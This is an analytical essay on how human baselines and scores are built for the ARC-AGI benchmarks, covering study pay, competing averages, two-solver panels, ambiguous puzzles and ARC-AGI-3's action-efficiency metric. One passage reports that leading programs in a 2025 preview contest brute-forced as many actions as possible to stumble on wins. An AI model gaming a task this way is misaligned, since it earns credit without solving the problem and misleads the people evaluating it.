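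Sessions lasted up to two hours, and only 55.5% of the online workers completed at least 70 of the 75 tasks. Each worker's score is the share of completed tasks they solved, so tasks they never reached did not lower their scores. Accuracy also fell slightly as the session went on. Ahn and colleagues found no sign that practice made people better at working out rules, and they suggest that tiredness or waning motivation may have contributed. A study with five tasks per person largely avoids fatigue and loss of motivation.

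### The ARC-AGI-2 study in San Diego

The foundation had to rely on averages measured by others for ARC-AGI-1, but it ran its own study for ARC-AGI-2, mostly at a venue in San Diego, between November 2024 and May 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that 407 people took part in 515 sessions of 90 minutes. Up to 34 sat in a conference room at once, each working alone at a computer. They first filled in a short survey and completed a tutorial.

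Participants received $115 to $150 for turning up, plus $5 for each task they solved, which was far more than online participants received. They had no fixed number of tasks and worked through as many as they could in the time. On average, they attempted 26 test grids per session and solved 16.

The researchers tested many more tasks than they needed because they expected to reject some. In a post on the study, Chollet and colleagues say that there were 1,417 tasks and that about 9 or 10 people attempted each one.

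The study used an unusual definition of an attempt, counting any view of a task that lasted more than five seconds. Someone who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds, disliked it and moved on was counted as having failed it, which lowered the average score. In the online study by LeGris and colleagues, an abandoned puzzle was treated as missing data and left out of the average.

### Five averages for one benchmark

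The San Diego study has given rise to several different averages.

| Average | What it measures | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Share of people who solved each test grid they attempted | Final ARC-AGI-2 tasks |
| 66% | Share of attempted tasks that the average person solved | Public evaluation set, according to the task repository |
| 62% | Share of all attempts at test grids that succeeded | All candidates, including rejected tasks |
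| 60% | "Human panel (average)" in the launch table | Semi-private set |
| About 53% | Estimated solvers per task, divided by nine | Semi-private set |

The 75% figure is the highest partly because it includes tasks that most people solved easily. Chollet and colleagues put those tasks in the public training set, which nobody uses to score models. The figure also includes credit for single test grids, not just whole tasks.

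According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes an AI system for these puzzles, 75 of the 120 public evaluation tasks have one test grid, 43 have two and 2 have three. If people had a 75% chance of solving each grid, independently, they would solve about 68% of those tasks. But someone who has understood the rule will usually get every grid right, so the extra grids should lower the score by less than seven points. The easy training tasks must therefore account for some of the gap between 75% and 66%.

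The 62% figure has the opposite problem, because it includes candidate puzzles that were too hard for the benchmark. It also gives more weight to fast participants, who made more attempts. Since they also tended to be accurate, the average person probably scored somewhat below 62% on the full pool.

The launch post gives no calculation for the 60%. ARC Prize published the figure in March 2025, two months before testing ended, so it may come from incomplete data. The ARC Prize repository gives 66% for the public evaluation tasks. Human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between the evaluation sets, so the semi-private average should be between 65% and 67%, not 60%.

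#### Where the 53% comes from

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a different method and gets a lower average. It estimates from a chart in the technical report that an average of 4.3 people solved each hidden evaluation task. Since nine or ten people reportedly tried each task, the average score would be below 50%. The author later re-read the chart as showing 4.8 solvers per task, which gives 53% if nine people tried each task and 48% if ten did.

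The number of solvers may well be right, but the number of people who tried each task looks too high. Chollet and colleagues count 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or 7.3 per grid. Dividing the attempts by the 1,417 tasks instead gives 9.5, which matches the published "9-10 participants", but this counts anyone who tried both grids of a two-grid task twice. If an average of 9.5 different people had tried each task, one attempt each at a single grid per task would have used up all 13,405 attempts, leaving none for the other 431 grids.

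The chart's caption refers to test grids, so the right denominator is the number of people per grid. That gives 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 people, or 66%, the same as the repository's average.

This match is not proof, because 7.3 is an average over all candidate tasks, and the researchers may have shown the evaluation tasks to more people than the rest. A count of who attempted each semi-private task would settle the question. About two-thirds is still the best estimate of the average score on the tasks used to test models, since 66% fits the published totals and the repository's figure, while 53% depends on a participant count that the totals contradict.

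### Could ambiguous puzzles be holding people back?

Two-thirds may seem low for puzzles that the foundation describes as relatively easy for people. The LessWrong post offers two possible explanations. The puzzles could be well made but hard enough that a capable person needs a lucky idea to solve them. Or some of them could have two or three equally good answers, so even a perfect solver would often miss the one marked correct.

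Ahn and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in ARC-AGI-1. People who got a task wrong often submitted the same wrong grid as others did. In one task about completing a pattern, three wrong answers together outnumbered the right one on the first attempt. The examples had apparently led many people to a reasonable rule that the designer did not intend.

AI models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 now limit how many of its tasks can have several equally good answers. Suppose a share *q* of the tasks had three such answers, with no reason to prefer the stored one. A perfect solver with two attempts would miss a third of those tasks on average and score 1 − *q*/3. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private set, which implies that *q* is at most about 13%, unless the model was lucky or had learned the designers' habits. Ambiguity of this kind would then lower people's scores by only about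 4 points. A task with two good answers doesn't lower the score of a solver who notices both, though many people may not.

Most of the missing third therefore reflects puzzles that participants did not work out in the time they spent on them, which depended partly on the pay.

### Paying people for each solved task

A bonus for every solved task should make people try harder, but in a fixed-length session it also gives them a reason to abandon hard puzzles.

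The San Diego figures give a rough estimate of how strong that reason was. A participant who solved 16 grids in a 90-minute session earned up to $80 in bonuses, or about 90 cents a minute. At that rate, another $5 took between five and six minutes to earn. Someone who expected a puzzle to take ten more minutes would therefore earn more by leaving it, even if they were certain to solve it. The puzzle would then count as a failure in the average, although the person could have solved it.

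There is some evidence that participants did not skip large numbers of tasks. Chollet and colleagues say that most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed, and occasionally returned to one they had not solved. The median time was also 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so the typical failed attempt must have lasted at least as long as the typical success. If most failures had been quick skips, the overall median would have been lower.

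But the timings don't rule out a milder version of the problem, in which people gave up on hard puzzles after three or four minutes. Most attempts, successful or not, lasted only a few minutes. The two-thirds average is best read as what people solve at that pace, and they would probably solve more with a fixed set of puzzles and no time limit.

In the online studies, a Mechanical Turk worker who had already secured the flat $10 fee had little to gain from thinking hard about the fifth puzzle, since the extra dollar depended on one task chosen at random. LeGris and colleagues accept that their averages depend on pay, time pressure and recruitment. They describe the result as how "a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at that rate of pay, not as a universal measure of human ability.

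### Who volunteers for a puzzle session

Although pay may have lowered the averages, the way participants were recruited may have raised them. Chollet and colleagues describe the San Diego participants as members of the general public, but they had signed up for a 90-minute puzzle session, and ARC Prize notes that only 70% of those who registered turned up. People who dislike puzzles, or expect to be bad at them, would be less likely to register.

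The foundation's main evidence against this concern is its survey, in which participants reported their occupation and their experience with technology, programming, mathematics and puzzles. None of these had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. If keen puzzlers did no better than the other participants, having too many of them would not have raised the average.

This evidence is useful but limited. The survey relied on people's ratings of their own abilities, which can be inaccurate. It also compared volunteers only with other volunteers. People with no interest in puzzles who took part anyway, for the money or out of curiosity, may differ from uninterested people who did not take part.

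The online samples have similar gaps. The studies by Johnson and colleagues and by LeGris and colleagues both required participants to complete a practice task and pass a quiz, which would have excluded anyone who could not follow the instructions or use the editor. Everyone in Ahn and colleagues' online sample was between 18 and 35, and about 61% had at least a bachelor's degree. None of the studies drew a random sample of adults, so the average adult's score could be well below the average volunteer's.

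## The best individual and the combined panel

Researchers also report the score of the best single person, the share of tasks that at least one person in a group solved (the union), and the share that at least two people solved. None of these scores describes a typical participant, and all three tend to be far above the average, but writers call all of them "human performance".

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people attempted the 100 tasks in the private set of ARC-AGI-1. One scored 97%, the other scored 98%, and together they solved every task. The best individual score is therefore 98%, while the combined panel's score is 100%. The two-solver score, which counts only tasks that both people solved, is 95% because one person missed three tasks and the other missed two different ones.

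### Who scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1?

ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 lists human scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, both labeled "Human panel (at least 2 humans)". If the 98% comes from the two private-set testers, the label is wrong, because 98% was one tester's individual score.

According to a note under the table, the ARC-AGI-1 panel was tested on the public tasks, which the two testers did not work on. In the online study by LeGris and colleagues, 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts, which also rounds to 98%. The 64.2% average in the next row of the table comes from their study, so the foundation may have taken the 98% from either source.

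The evidence still suggests that the 98% figure is one person's score. *ARC Prize 2025* repeats the account of the two testers, and the foundation's leaderboard has attributed the figure to a "Stem Grad". But the launch table used the same label for this figure, which probably came from one person, and for a figure from a group of about 400.

The foundation has published almost nothing about the two testers. They were clearly not typical, because the average online worker solved about 60% of the public evaluation tasks in two attempts. In their report on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues write that very intelligent people can solve more than 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with little effort. They consider this a flaw because the benchmark could not measure differences among the most able people.

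Ten AI models now score 98.5% on the semi-private set. That is half a point, or half a task, from the best human score on record for ARC-AGI-1, which was set on different tasks, so it is fair to conclude that the models have matched that person. But only two people were tested, and in a group of a hundred, someone might well have solved every task.

### Tasks that anyone in a group solved

In the online study, the combined panel did far better than the average participant. About ten people completed each public evaluation task. With three attempts each, their average success rate was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. With one attempt, the average fell by more than 16 points to 47.8%, while the panel's score fell by only three points to 95.8%.

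LeGris and colleagues list these union figures in a column headed "best", which is easy to misread. No participant scored 98.8%. Each person received only five tasks in the evaluation phase, so the study doesn't show how the best individual would have done on all 400. A third of the participants solved every task they tried, but a perfect score on five tasks is weak evidence about the other 395.

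A union also depends on the size of the group, because adding a person can raise it but never lower it. Five of the 400 evaluation tasks went unsolved in three attempts, but LeGris and colleagues point out that this means only that nobody in a group of about ten succeeded. An early AI system, which used GPT-4o to write thousands of small programs per task, solved two of the nine evaluation tasks that no person had solved within two attempts. This gives their caution some support, since those two tasks were evidently solvable and a larger human group might have solved them too.

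### How ARC-AGI-2 reached 100%

The foundation built the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 into the benchmark, so it is not a result in the same sense. In their post on the San Diego study, Chollet and colleagues say that they excluded as too challenging any of the 1,417 candidate tasks that fewer than two people solved within two attempts. The two-solver score on the rest therefore had to be 100%, however well or badly people did, provided that enough tasks remained.

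The critic who put the ARC-AGI-2 average at about 53% also counted more than 300 candidates in the report's chart of solvers that fewer than two people had solved. If these had not been excluded, the two-solver score on the full pool would have been roughly 80%. This estimate is loose because the chart seems to count test grids instead of tasks, and some candidates had fewer testers than others.

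A newer benchmark, *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), gives a cleaner comparison. It uses the same kind of coloured grids for puzzles based on everyday things and physical processes, such as ice melting in hot water. The researchers assigned each of the 200 tasks to at least six undergraduates, who each had one attempt. For 93.5% of the tasks, at least two people gave a correct answer, or 96% if small slips in drawing the answer are allowed. The average share of correct answers was 58%, or 69% with those slips allowed.

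Chen and colleagues kept the tasks that fewer than two people solved. One of them, which only one of six participants solved, depends on Kepler's second law, by which a line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If they had followed the ARC-AGI-2 procedure and dropped the 13 tasks that failed on the strict count, they could also have reported a human score of 100%, without anyone solving more tasks.

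#### Was one correct grid enough?

Solving a task requires getting every test grid right, but Chollet and colleagues let a task through the first screening if at least two people solved "one or more" of its grids. A task could therefore have advanced without anyone fully solving it, for example if two people solved the first grid but failed the second. This could affect many tasks, since 45 of the 120 in the public evaluation set have more than one test grid.

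The report describes a later check in which "two independent human testers completed every task" in the three evaluation sets. This would close the gap, but the report cites the same chart of solvers as evidence, and a count of solvers per grid cannot show that the same two people solved every grid in a task. The claim is therefore secure for single grids and likely, but less well documented, for whole tasks.

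The rule for ARC-AGI-3 leaves no such doubt. Ten people tried each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* requires that at least two of them finish every level on their first encounter with the game. Games that fell short went back to the developer for changes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* again says that people can solve 100% of the games, and the figure again follows from how the foundation chose them.

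### The arithmetic of two solvers

A two-solver rule can turn a middling average into a near-perfect panel score. Suppose that *n* people try a task and each has the same independent chance *p* of solving it. The task fails the rule if nobody solves it or if exactly one person does, so the chance that it passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If nine people each have an independent one-half chance of solving a task, the probability that nobody solves it is 1/512 and the probability that exactly one person does is 9/512. The task passes if at least two people solve it, which has a probability of 502/512, or 98%. A benchmark made of such tasks would have an average human score of 50% and a two-solver score of 98%.

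| Chance that one person solves the task | At least one of nine | At least two of nine | At least two of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 65% | 26% | 18% |
| 1 in 4 | 92% | 70% | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 98% | 94% |
| 2 in 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

The table includes a column for seven people because the published totals imply about seven attempts per test grid, although the foundation reports nine or ten participants per task.

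The top row shows the weakness of the rule. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of nine will solve it. Some very hard tasks therefore get in by luck, and each would probably fail the rule if a new group tried it. Suppose there are 200 candidate tasks, and each person has a one-in-two chance of solving any task in the easier half and a one-in-nine chance of solving any task in the harder half. About 98 of the easier tasks would pass and about 26 of the harder ones. The two-solver score on these 124 tasks is 100% because the rule admits only tasks that at least two people solved. If nine new people tried the same 124 tasks, only about 103, or 83%, would be solved by at least two of them.

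The real pool was surely less lopsided. People solved about two-thirds of the tasks they attempted in the evaluation sets, so tasks with a one-in-nine chance of being solved must be a minority. But that average is also slightly too high, because it includes the lucky successes that got some tasks into the sets. Testing a second group of participants, without removing any tasks afterwards, would give fairer estimates of both figures.

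The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. With about eight answers per task and a 58% chance that each was correct, nearly 99% of the ARCANA tasks should have had at least two solvers. Only 93.5% did, because some tasks were far harder than others.

### Why ARC Prize reports a panel

ARC Prize wants to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and it treats the gap between human and machine performance as its measure of what AI still lacks. It says AGI will have arrived when nobody can find such tasks any more. For this purpose, it must first establish that people can solve each puzzle. If a puzzle has a wrong answer key or a rule that no one could infer, a model's failure on it is not evidence that the model lacks an ability.

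One solver is nearly enough to show that a task is within human reach. Nobody fills in a large grid correctly by accident, so a single exact answer shows that a person can get from the examples to the stored solution. If a second person solves it independently, it is unlikely that the first succeeded only by sharing some odd idea with the designer. The average solve rate is not a measure of whether people can solve a task, because it also falls when they are tired or keen to move on. A task that 60% of people solve is within human reach whether the other 40% were unable to solve it or just gave up early.

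This argument still has force even though models now score so well. GPT-6.2 fails the equivalent of five tasks in the semi-private set. If at least two members of the public solved each of those tasks after a few minutes' thought, people can do something the model did not.

The panel does not justify calling the tasks "easy". A task could qualify with only two solvers out of seven or nine, and a puzzle that most of a group of paid volunteers fail is hard. The foundation's phrase "easy for humans" fits many ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but the selection rule guarantees only that some people can solve them.

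### A group against one model

Critics object to leaderboards that list the 100% human panel score in the same column as the scores of single models, because readers will naturally take it for what one person can do. No known individual has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The figure combines the successes of about 400 people, each of whom saw only a fraction of the tasks.

The objection is right about the label, but the missing individual score proves less than it seems to, because nobody in San Diego had time to attempt a whole set. Participants attempted about 26 test grids in a 90-minute session. The public evaluation set has 167, which would take nine or ten hours at that pace. The best individual human score on ARC-AGI-2 is unknown and could be 80% or 99%.

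Even a very strong individual is unlikely to score exactly 100%. Someone who could solve 98% of all such tasks would get a perfect score on a set of 120 only about 9% of the time. A panel doesn't have this problem, because one member's mistake doesn't lower the panel's score if two others get the task right.

A panel also differs from a person in that its members never had to agree on an answer. The foundation already knew the solution to each task and checked whether at least two people had found it, however many others had not. A real team would have to work out which of its members was right. If two people out of nine had the correct grid and four others shared the same wrong one, a vote would choose the wrong grid.

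### Pooling the models' answers

If people may pool their successes, perhaps models should be allowed to as well. Some critics have proposed an AI panel on the same terms, and there is enough data for a rough estimate of how it would perform.

The foundation's own researchers pooled machine results years ago. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries combined solved 49%. They took this as a warning that brute-force search could solve almost half of the benchmark, not as a machine score to compare with a human one.

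*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* reports a more recent test of a system that combined three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5). For each test grid, the system collected up to 29 candidate answers, some from text, some from images of the puzzle and some from programs that the models wrote. At least one candidate was right on 144 of the 167 public test grids (86.2%). GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard at the time, had scored 54.2% on the semi-private set.

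So pooling took the models of that period most of the way from 54% to the human panel's 100%. The comparison is rough, partly because the two figures come from different sets and one counts grids while the other counts tasks. Also, 21 of the 29 candidates came from GPT-5.2, so the pool is more like one solver making repeated attempts than a group of individuals. Requiring two correct candidates would have lowered the total, because on at least one grid only one candidate was right.

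The remaining gap between 86% and 100% means little, because the human score excludes tasks that people failed. Removing the 23 grids that no candidate solved would raise the pooled models' score to 100% too.

In the same experiment, the system could submit only two answers per grid, and a model acting as judge chose them from all the candidates. The final score was 76.7%, almost ten points below the share of grids for which at least one candidate was correct. A human team limited to two answers would probably lose some correct answers in the same way, though no one has measured how many.

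Chen and colleagues made the opposite comparison on ARCANA. They gave each model twelve tries per task across different prompts, counted the task as solved if any try succeeded, and compared the model's score with the average score of people who had one try. GPT-5.2 reached 48% on the strict count, against 58% for people. This comparison favors the model, so the result would have been much less informative if GPT-5.2 had scored higher than people.

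Pooling current models can add little on ARC-AGI-2, because GPT-6.2 alone scores 95.8%. A panel that included it would score between 95.8% and 100%, depending on whether other models solve the tasks that GPT-6.2 fails.

### Can one solver reach 100%?

Ambiguous puzzles give a panel another advantage over an individual. If a puzzle has three equally good answers, a perfect solver with two attempts will give the stored answer two times out of three. In a group of seven such solvers, at least two will give it 99% of the time, because different people guess differently. The two-person rule therefore does almost nothing to keep ambiguous tasks out, and a panel can score 100% on a benchmark where no individual could expect to get everything right.

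A few such tasks would be enough. If ten of the 120 tasks in a set each had three equally good answers, a perfect solver would average about 97% and would get all 120 right less than 2% of the time.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether real tasks are like this, but *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* gives some public examples. In one, a key in the grid links symbols to colours. In the test grid, the key could work as it did in the examples or in reverse. Every candidate answer used the simpler reading, but the stored answer requires the reversed one. Johan Land, the solver's creator, calls this arguably an artificial source of difficulty.

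In another task, a pattern has to be stamped at marked places, but the examples don't show whether a pattern that runs over the edge of the grid should be cut off at the border or left out altogether. Twelve candidates gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The judge identified the border as the only uncertain part and submitted one grid for each possibility, which solved the task.

In a third task, water flows downwards in the examples, but one of the test grids has walls in its way. Most candidates ignored the walls. The examples don't show whether walls block the water, but a person familiar with water will probably soon assume that they do. So some of the apparent ambiguity for models may come from an expectation that people share and the model lacks or fails to apply.

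The critic who estimated the 53% average suspected that ambiguity might cap ARC-AGI-2 scores at a low level. After a version of Gemini reached 85%, the critic admitted not having thought such a score possible, and predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. In September 2026, GPT-6 solved 114 of the 120 tasks, exactly 95.0%. GPT-6.2 refuted the prediction in November by solving 115, or 95.8%.

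The margin is small, but the rise from 85% is strong evidence against a low ceiling. It better fits the critic's other suggestion, that the puzzles are simply hard, in which case models might approach 100%. Some of the last five tasks that GPT-6.2 failed may still be ambiguous. If so, the highest score a solver could expect without luck is between 96% and 100%.

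## Counting actions against the median player

On the grid puzzles, everyone who solves a task gets the same credit, whether it took one minute or ten, but in ARC-AGI-3, players score higher if they finish a level in fewer actions. This scoring rule applies Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning, which the grid puzzles could test only indirectly.

*ARC-AGI-3* names several resources that a player uses while learning a game, including time, computing power, the number of situations explored and the risk of losing progress. The foundation uses the number of actions to represent them all. People and programs play through the same controls, so their action counts are comparable, unlike their thinking time or power use. Counting actions also penalises brute force. The two best programs in a 2025 preview contest tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.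 Such a program may finish a level, but it will need far more actions than a player who has understood the game.

The count includes the actions a player takes to learn how a game works as well as those taken to win it. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that ARC Prize uses only a person's first run at a game, because later runs would measure memory. ARC Prize could not be sure that the people who had played the preview games online were new to them, so it planned a controlled study for the full benchmark.

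### From action counts to a score

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), starts with single levels. Let *h* be the human reference count for a level and *a* the number of actions the model took to complete it. Then

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A level that the model does not complete scores zero. If the human reference is 100 actions, the formula gives these results:

| Model's actions | Level score |
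|---|---|
| 500 | 4% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 141 | 50% |
| 120 | 69% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 93 or fewer | 115% |

The foundation adapted the idea from a robot navigation measure that rewards a robot for reaching its goal by a short path. A simple ratio would give half credit to a model that took twice as many actions as a person. The foundation considered that too generous, so it squares the ratio.

Scoring each level separately keeps the long levels from outweighing the short ones. In the game vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50. If the foundation compared only whole-game totals, five wasted actions on level 6 would cancel out any advantage a player had gained on level 1.

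The levels then count in proportion to their number, so level 5 has five times the weight of level 1. The tutorial level counts least because a program can sometimes finish it by luck. For a game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*,

game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), Σ *l* × (score on level *l*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) ).

The first term is a limit set by how far the model got, and the second is the weighted average of the level scores. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

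ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* illustrates the limit with a game of five levels, of which a model completes four. The weights of the completed levels add up to 10 out of 15, so the model can score at most 66.7%, however efficiently it played. Here is such a game with invented action counts:

| Level (and weight) | Human reference | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
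| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 7.90 out of 15, or 52.7%. Missing level 5 lowered the model's score by 33 points, and slow play on level 3 lowered it by another 15. If the model had earned 115% on all four completed levels, its weighted average would have been 76.7%, which the limit would have cut to 66.7%.

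#### Stopping a model at five times the human count

To control costs, the foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human reference count of actions. A model that finished on its last permitted action would earn only 4% for the level, so the foundation considers the lost credit negligible.

That is right for the level itself, but players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also gets no credit for later levels. Suppose a model needs six times the human action count on level 2 of a six-level game and exactly the human count on every other level. It would score 91% without the cutoff and 5% with it, though such recoveries may be rare.

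### Where the 1.15 cap applies

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the one above. It caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and squares the result, so a level could score up to 132%, but the paper's text gives the range of level scores as 0% to 115%.

The current documentation confirms the prose version. ARC Prize defines the level score as the squared ratio and says a model that beats the human reference can receive "at most 1.15". The release notes for its software toolkit (ARC Prize, 2026) also give a level score cap of 115%. Outside researchers who reproduced the scoring use the same order, squaring before capping. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a system that plays the games, says the official scorecards use this version.

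The order of capping and squaring affects how much fast levels can make up for a slow one. Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game. With the cap applied after squaring, it can take up to 26% more actions than the human reference on level 6, the most heavily weighted level, and still score 100% for the game. If the cap were applied before squaring, it could take up to 127% more.

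### The human study in San Francisco

The human counts come from weekly sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize recruited members of the public of varied ages, incomes, jobs and education, and did not tell them that the study involved AI. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants played each game once, without having seen it before. According to *VISTA* (2026), which uses the results as a human reference, they had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30.

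Participants received a base payment, which the foundation has put at about $130 in one post and $115 in another, plus $5 for every game they finished. They earned nothing extra for using fewer actions. They therefore had good reason to try a key and see what happened instead of thinking first, so the human action counts are probably higher than they would be if the foundation had paid people to use fewer actions.

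*ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games by 486 participants, though an earlier post about the study gives 458 participants. The paper's totals come to about six attempts per person, but ARC Prize later wrote that participants attempted about nine games per session. The foundation excluded some sessions from its data, which may explain part of the difference.

The number of testers varied by game. In the foundation's table of the 25 public games, most have between 10 and 15 plays, and one, lp85, has 54. The reference count for a typical level therefore comes from about ten people at most, and from fewer on levels where some of them got stuck.

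### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the reference on each level was the second-best tester's action count, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current rules to 14 April. Since then, the foundation has ranked everyone who completed the level by action count and used the middle person's count. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts (the "upper median"), so with four people the reference is the third-best.

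Suppose five testers complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and a model takes 30. Under the old rule, the reference was 24 and the model scored (24/30)², or 64%. Under the new rule, the reference is 30 and the model scores 100% for the same moves.

The foundation said it made the change mainly because of luck. In at least one level, players could not tell at the start which route was shortest, and a wrong early choice ruled out the lowest possible action count however well they played afterwards. With a reference as strict as the second-best player, one unlucky guess could dominate the score. The foundation raised the cap for a related reason, having seen testers easily beat the reference on most levels of a game and still score below 100% because of one weak level.

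According to ARC Prize, the two changes raised the scores of both people and AI by only about half a percentage point. That figure does not carry over to later models, because the leading models in spring 2026 completed very few levels, and an easier reference cannot raise a model's score on a level it never finishes. A model that finished most levels with somewhat more actions than the second-best tester would have gained much more.

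#### Levels that the new rule did not change

The change made no difference to the reference on levels that only two or three people completed. With three players, the middle one is the second-best, and with two, the slower one is. In the foundation's table, bp35 and sp80 had two finishers each, and g50t, ka59 and su15 had three each. The median player is therefore still the second-best player on the final levels of these five games, which have the most weight.

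Even with more finishers, the reference can depend heavily on who was tested. If the tester who took 20 actions in the example had been absent, four people would have remained, and the upper median would have been 40 instead of 30. A model that took 40 actions would then have scored 100% instead of 56%. These errors partly cancel out over the hundreds of levels in the hidden games, but they make the score on any single level unreliable.

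#### Comparing scores from before and after April

The foundation also reissued 15 of the public games on 14 April, so scores from before and after that date differ in two ways. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that the total reference count for these games had risen 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. If a model plays exactly as before and the reference is 11.3% higher, its score rises by about 24% on a level where it is below the cap, for example from 50% to 62%.

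The 11.3% reflects both the new rule and changes to the games. With the same game and testers, the median can never be lower than the second-best count. Yet the total for su15 fell by 36% and the total for ka59 by 12%, so the games or the test data must have changed there too.

### The players the median leaves out

The median covers only the people who completed the level. Suppose ten people had tried the level in the example and only the five listed had completed it. The reference would still be 30 actions, so a model that took 30 would score 100%. It would have tied with one tester, done worse than two and done better than seven, including the five who did not finish.

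Testers often got stuck, and finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games. The game lp85 lowers this figure slightly because it had many plays and a low success rate. If every game counts equally, the average is 45%. All ten testers of r11l finished it, but in 15 of the games fewer than half did.

The effect of leaving people out grows towards the end of a game, where the levels have the most weight. Of the 13 people who played su15, only three got past level 4 of nine. From level 5 on, the human reference is the second-best count among those three. A model that equals it has done better than 11 of the 13 people who started.

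Most of these people did not run out of time. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well under the 20-minute limit, while the median successful one lasted 8.1 minutes. Some might have finished if they had kept going, but the $5 bonus gave them a reason to move on, as in the ARC-AGI-2 study.

#### The average tester's score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI published no calculation, and it had an interest in a modest human figure because it was arguing that its model's low score was misleading.

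The foundation's own table provides a rough check on the estimate. It lists the number of levels completed in the ten best plays of each game. If every tester had matched the human reference on every level they completed, the average score would have been between 59% and 64%, counting each game equally. (This is a range because the table does not list the levels completed in the remaining plays.) Real testers often took more actions than the reference, so an average of 48% is quite believable.

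Even people who finish a game tend to score below 100%, because a player can gain at most 15 points on a level but can lose nearly 100. Suppose all levels have equal weight, and a player who finishes the game uses 20% fewer actions than the reference on half of them and 20% more on the other half. The first half score 115% each, which is the cap, and the second half score 69%, so the player averages 92%.

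A score of 100% is therefore far above what a typical participant achieved. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is still true, but it is based on the two-solver rule and doesn't show how many games one person would finish.

The 48% applies only to the public games. The hidden games are harder, so the average tester probably finished fewer of them. But the reference counts for those games also come from people who found them hard, so the size of the difference is difficult to guess.

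#### Was the human score rigged?

In *momom2's shortform*, forum commenter momom2 called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" games and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The commenter objected that the foundation took the median only among successes, never gave an average human score, and designed a metric that came close to testing whether a model matched the best human.

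The complaint about the missing average is fair, and a competitor in the benchmark had to supply an estimate. But the choice of reference did not create the gap of March 2026, because models that scored below 1% would still have looked very weak against an average of 48%.

The rules first compared models with the second-best player and later with the median, so the claim about the best human is wrong under either version. The formula also gives partial credit, and a model that takes 41% more actions than the reference player still gets half. Scores do tend to cluster at the extremes in practice, but the foundation attributes this to how the models play. It found that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game. It had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish.

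### GPT-6 Astra's action counts

Action counts are the clearest evidence that a model has passed the human reference. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

These counts come from the provider-adapter run at the model's highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%, and not from the better-known 99.9% run.

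If a model uses 51.7% fewer actions than the reference on a level, the squared ratio is about 4.3, but the cap cuts it to 1.15. A model that used only 7% fewer would earn the same score.

The result does not show that Astra beat the best people. If five testers take 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions, a model that halves the median takes 15 and beats them all, but it would come second if the fastest tester had taken 12. But the comparison includes only people who finished, and many others got stuck, so the model's advantage over the typical person who tried the game is larger than its advantage over the median finisher.

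### What the score cannot show above the human reference

No game can score above 100%, so the ceiling is stricter than the 115% suggests. Three models that used 100, 93 and 40 actions wherever the reference was 100 would all score 100%. The extra 15 points on a level can only make up for slow play on another level of the same game. *Witness* (2026), a separate set of puzzle games that borrows the RHAE formula, makes the same point and adds that the bonus cannot make up for an unsolved level.

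Under the current formula, a model can score 100% even if it is slower than the reference on some levels. In the six-level game above, it can be 26% slower on the last level and still score 100%. ARC Prize wrote in its post on the human study that a model with 100% had beaten every level at or above the median player's efficiency, which does not follow under this formula. GPT-6.2's 100.00% shows that it completed every level of every game and that fast levels balanced any slow ones.

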